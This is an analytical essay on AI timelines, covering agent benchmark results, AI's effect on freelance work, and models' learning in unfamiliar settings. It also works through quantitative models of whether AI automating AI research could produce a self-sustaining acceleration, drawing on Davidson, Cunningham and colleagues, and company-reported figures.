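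Another test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with verifiable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate at 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Gemini also has a separate score of 77.4%, which appears to give credit for partly finished work. This suggests that it often completes most of a task but not all of it. If so, a fairly small improvement could raise the pass rate a lot.

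Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that AI could replace the people who do this work. Brand and Burnham note that in all three of their tests, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. It never has to ask what a client wants, respond to feedback or follow a company's unwritten policies. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time delegating and checking.

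### What has happened to freelance work

Benchmark gains should carry over to freelance work sooner than to most employment, because clients already divide the work into separate projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, which covers more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education and ratings also became worse predictors of whom clients hired, while their hourly rates became a better one.

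Small jobs seem to have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers saw a clear effect of AI on contracts worth $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so AI probably caused much less than the full entry-level drop.

AI has also created work for people who repair its output. Listings for these jobs on Freelancer.com rose 87% to 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. One editor spent two to three hours on each card in an AI-generated tarot deck of about 100 images. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

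These figures suggest that AI is taking over small, self-contained tasks while people remain responsible for larger ones. We would expect this pattern if timelines are long, but also in the early stage of a fast transition, so the figures are weak evidence of how soon AI could take over the larger projects.

### Whether models now learn better in unfamiliar settings

Erdil said rapid improvement at Pokémon games would change his forecast more than revenue growth would, especially if the model knew no walkthrough for them. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was terrible at Pokémon. According to 80,000 Hours, Fable 5 has now finished Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours using only images of the game, which is about as fast as a person. But FireRed is a remake of one of the most documented games in the series, so Fable 5 has passed only the easier version of Erdil's test.

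ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the harder version, because it puts models in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. The best model scored less than 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, achieved with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

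The difference between those scores suggests that better record-keeping can partly make up for a model's inability to learn permanently. OpenAI has added a similar feature to its coding agent, Codex. Earlier versions summarised their work whenever they ran out of space, and could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can keep separate notes and search its earlier work. This helps it continue a long project, but nobody has shown that a model with months of notes improves at a job as much as an employee would.

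Models have probably also become better at applying their skills to tasks they weren't trained on. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's o1, which improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it specifically for it. It also reports that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. The evidence from open-ended research is less encouraging. By September 2026, AI had solved six of the 50 unsolved problems in a new FrontierMath collection, but people had chosen the problems and written programs to check the answers. Models did badly when they had to decide what was worth measuring, as when METR asked them for new tests of AI.

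It is much harder to tell how much of these gains came from more training compute. Fable 5 used about 30 times more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet if the forum guess for the largest models of 2026 applies to it, but Anthropic had also had more than a year to improve its methods and its training on agent tasks. Tsvi's point that models need far more data than people is also hard to settle. Abram replies that larger models generally learn more from the same data, and that researchers have matched GPT-2's language ability using about as much text as a person learns from. Neither fact shows how efficiently a model could learn a job.

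A better experiment would use models of different sizes trained with the same methods, and give them unfamiliar tasks written after their training ended. If the larger models improved more between their first attempt and their tenth, that would be direct evidence that compute helps models learn from experience. A longer trial could place an agent in a company for several months and compare its progress with a new employee's. If agents improved only after developers built training environments for that job, their skills would still transfer only narrowly, and the date when AI could do most jobs would depend heavily on how quickly developers could produce training data for each one.

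## Whether AI that does AI research would weaken the dependence on compute

AI progress could become very fast even if AI doesn't soon do most jobs, because speeding up AI development only requires automating AI research. AI companies have plenty of examples of this work, since their own staff do it every day, and a computer can check many of the results. If ten to a hundred times more training compute is enough to automate AI research, algorithms might then keep improving quickly without much larger computers. Forecasters call this the software feedback loop.

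The *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI doing AI research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* explains that the scenario assumes very strong coding agents will mature into research agents that understand experiments better. That may not take a huge improvement. Jack Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026) points out that many of an AI researcher's tasks take a person only a few hours, and that the time horizons METR measures for AI models are already longer than that.

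AI could vastly increase the labour available for AI research. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest AI innovations. A company with an AI as good as one of them could run thousands or millions of copies.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

AI could speed up research long before it could do all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they prioritised it.

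He first estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train the stronger system than the weaker one. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger, and it might take two more improvements of that size | about 5 OOMs |
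| Human brains | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training | about 2 OOMs |
| Length of lessons | Some tasks might need only seconds of experience per lesson, and others months | more than 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Firms may get little use from AI until it can do nearly the whole job | smaller than otherwise |

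None of this evidence is strong. Davidson himself called the extrapolation from IQ "heroic", and Kokotajlo and Cotra both now doubt that models must train mostly on long tasks to learn to do them.

Davidson then estimated how quickly developers would cross the gap. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first, and by 0.4 once the largest run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing the four-OOM gap would take eight years. A more detailed simulation with additional bottlenecks gave about 12 years, which fell to five when AI also did some of the research and raised economic output. When he varied all the inputs, the median was three years.

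The effect of automation follows from simple arithmetic. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the rest, so the amount of research they get done rises by at least:

minimum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

It can rise further because a company can run many copies of the AI on the automated tasks. The extra copies help less the more the remaining human tasks slow the overall work. Under Davidson's best guess, the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

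| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date from the biological anchors forecast under the same assumptions about the compute required. Some of that difference came from his higher estimates of future spending, so AI's help with research accounts for less than the full ten years.

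His growth rates now look far too low. Like Cotra, he expected algorithms to improve slowly, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, their combined growth reaches four orders of magnitude in 3.7 years, even without help from AI. If automation shortened that time by the same proportion as in his simulation, the same growth would take about a year and a half.

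Davidson's best guess is that AI could automate 20% of tasks after a training run equivalent to 1e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the forum guess for the largest 2026 runs is right, they are 0.3 to 2.2 orders of magnitude short of that, depending on how fast algorithms have improved. The short crossing could therefore start soon, though Davidson is also guessing how the share of tasks AI can automate depends on compute.

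### When the loop sustains itself

Automating research would speed it up, but the speed-up might not last, because improvements also get harder to find. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress can show both effects if research effort R replaces experimental compute:

change in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, β measures how quickly further improvements get harder, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose that better algorithms produce better AI researchers, so that R grows in proportion to A^φ even when the company has no more chips. Then:

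growth rate of A ∝ A^(φλ − β)

If φλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If φλ is smaller, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

For example, if λ and β both equal 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. If the better AI resulting from one doubling triples research effort, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long. If it raises effort by only 50%, the next doubling takes a third longer. So even fully automated research could slow down.

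In theory, a loop that keeps getting faster produces infinite growth in finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to meet obstacles long before that, so that progress follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the curve would flatten.

### The limit from experiments

Astral Codex Ten quotes a worked example of how fast AI could advance AI research. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double algorithmic efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can match them, a doubling might be 100 times harder and take four million researcher-years. A company that had trained such an AI with 1e32 FLOP could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training hardware. The copies would finish that work in about two weeks, or a month by the example's more cautious figure.

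But those copies would also need chips for their experiments. Economists often describe this kind of limit with the following formula:

research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and E is experimental compute, both relative to today, and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. The equal weights are only for illustration. This is what more labour would achieve with the same experimental compute:

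| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times more labour | 1,000 times more | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3x | 266x | no limit |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| Poorly (ρ = −0.5) | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |

In the last row, the loop has to fade, because even an unlimited number of researchers would only quadruple research effort. Davidson's best guess for how well one kind of task can make up for another was −0.5, based on weakly relevant evidence from the rest of the economy. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

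Experiments could become less of a limit as algorithms improve, since the same chips can then run more experiments. AI might also choose better experiments. But many of the best past improvements worked mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more training compute.

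They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because companies were making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that use small runs well. There is some evidence that they would find them. The training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. But the field's compute was growing fast during that period, so this doesn't show how fast small runs would improve without that growth.

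Today's AI agents seem to run out of research ideas before they run out of compute. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply but almost none after the first few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more at roughly $2,500 per 1% gain. This result comes from a single agent run, but it suggests that more copies of current models would add little on this kind of problem.

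### The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used existing data to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure AI's capability in ECI points, which turns the condition into:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The calculation assumes a return of 1, because both have grown about threefold a year. It also assumes that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as extra compute does, by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. Research effort would therefore have to rise by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for each additional ECI point.

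To estimate the actual rise, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), so by this estimate the loop doesn't sustain itself.

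Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes people's own productivity, while much research spending goes on compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has that weight, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It equals the growth rate of research effort (1.1) divided by the ECI points that better algorithms add each year (7.1). The record has been rising by 14 points a year, and if algorithms have recently provided nearly all of that, the threshold falls to about 8%. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting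 that growth as research effort would raise the threshold again.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase in the return. If AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the return over the last four would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

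Even then, the acceleration could end quickly. If AI can't improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, making the other half free would only double efficiency. AI might also become much better at optimising code without improving as much elsewhere. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a stronger case for this, arguing that AI can't get good at most work without practice and that companies lack the necessary data. Simulations wouldn't solve this, because AI researchers couldn't tell whether a system was doing well at work they didn't yet understand.

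More capable AI also earns money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their framework but expect it to be slower. The loop could keep progress accelerating, but only by adding compute, so progress would still depend on compute.

### From faster coding to faster research

The AI Futures Project models the loop in more detail. In its model, the number of experiments a company can run depends on both its programmers, whether human or AI, and its experimental compute. Research effort is that number multiplied by research taste, which is how much the company learns from each experiment it chooses. This effort improves algorithms, with diminishing returns, and better algorithms make AI better at both coding and choosing experiments.

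A large speed-up in coding therefore produces a much smaller speed-up in research. In the formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.5, doubling coding speed increases the number of experiments 1.4-fold. The 20-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo expects when AI can replace programmers increases it only 2.7-fold. The project uses its own values, but the pattern is similar, so progress after the automated coder depends heavily on how quickly AI develops research taste.

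Around the start of 2026, one of the project's forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up software research as a whole by 1.1x, which corresponds to a coding speed-up of about 1.2x in the same formula. By April, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding speed-up was 2x. The 1.1x and 2x figures measure different things, but they suggest that the project's estimate of AI's current contribution rose substantially in a few months.

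### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed measure of AI's role in research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

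According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index is therefore self-reported and relies on ratings by the company's own AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. They may then be able to check the index.

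The other evidence comes from several places, including the data that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | under 1% in February, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, rated by Claude |
| Productivity of Anthropic's engineers | about 4x | their own estimates |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8x from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
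| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic since October 2025 | 1.9x | METR, using Anthropic's own index |
| OpenAI models on research tasks | flat | OpenAI's figures, as Ramez Naam reads them |

The measures of activity have risen far more than those of progress. If Claude had fully automated the 26% of work it leads, Davidson's formula would imply a research speed-up of 1.35x to 2.5x. The real effect is probably smaller because people still supervise that work, and the other 74% may include the decisions that matter most.

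The best evidence that AI is already speeding up progress is METR's assessment, in which METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI. But the timing doesn't fit the index well, because the faster period began in October 2025 and Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February. Claude may have helped a lot while people still led, or other causes may have mattered more at first. The ECI record also started rising faster in 2024, before coding agents were very useful, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that the loop is responsible.

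Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace. That doesn't clearly conflict with METR's estimate, which is uncertain and just under a doubling. The flat results that Naam sees at OpenAI are harder to reconcile with a strong feedback loop, although they would make sense if AI has sped up coding much more than the rest of research. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. That still seems reasonable for the industry as a whole, though Anthropic may since have sped up more than that.

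### How the loop changes the dates

How much the loop matters to a forecast depends on how much the forecaster expects from each OOM. One forecaster might think four more OOMs of effective compute would be enough for transformative AI, and another might think it would take eight. In this example, counting from mid-2026, compute grows 4x a year for two OOMs and 1.5x a year afterwards, and algorithms start out improving 3x a year. AI takes over AI research after the first two OOMs of effective compute, in spring 2028.

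| Algorithmic progress | Date if 4 OOMs are enough | Date if it takes 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute growth | early 2031 | late 2043 |
| Stays at 3x a year | mid-2030 | mid-2036 |
| Doubles its speed once, to 9x a year | summer 2029 | early 2033 |
| Doubles its speed with every tenfold gain in efficiency | end of 2029 | spring 2031 |

The first forecaster's date moves by less than two years across the whole table, because most of the orders of magnitude that forecast requires arrive before compute growth slows. The second forecaster's date moves by more than 12 years. A self-sustaining loop would almost eliminate their disagreement.

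Forecasters differ widely on how likely a strong acceleration is. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

Someone who expects little from each OOM will probably also doubt that two OOMs are enough to automate AI research. If the second forecaster thinks automating it takes six, AI would not take over the research until mid-2033. Even a self-sustaining loop would then make their date only about a year earlier, moving it from mid-2036 to the second half of 2035.
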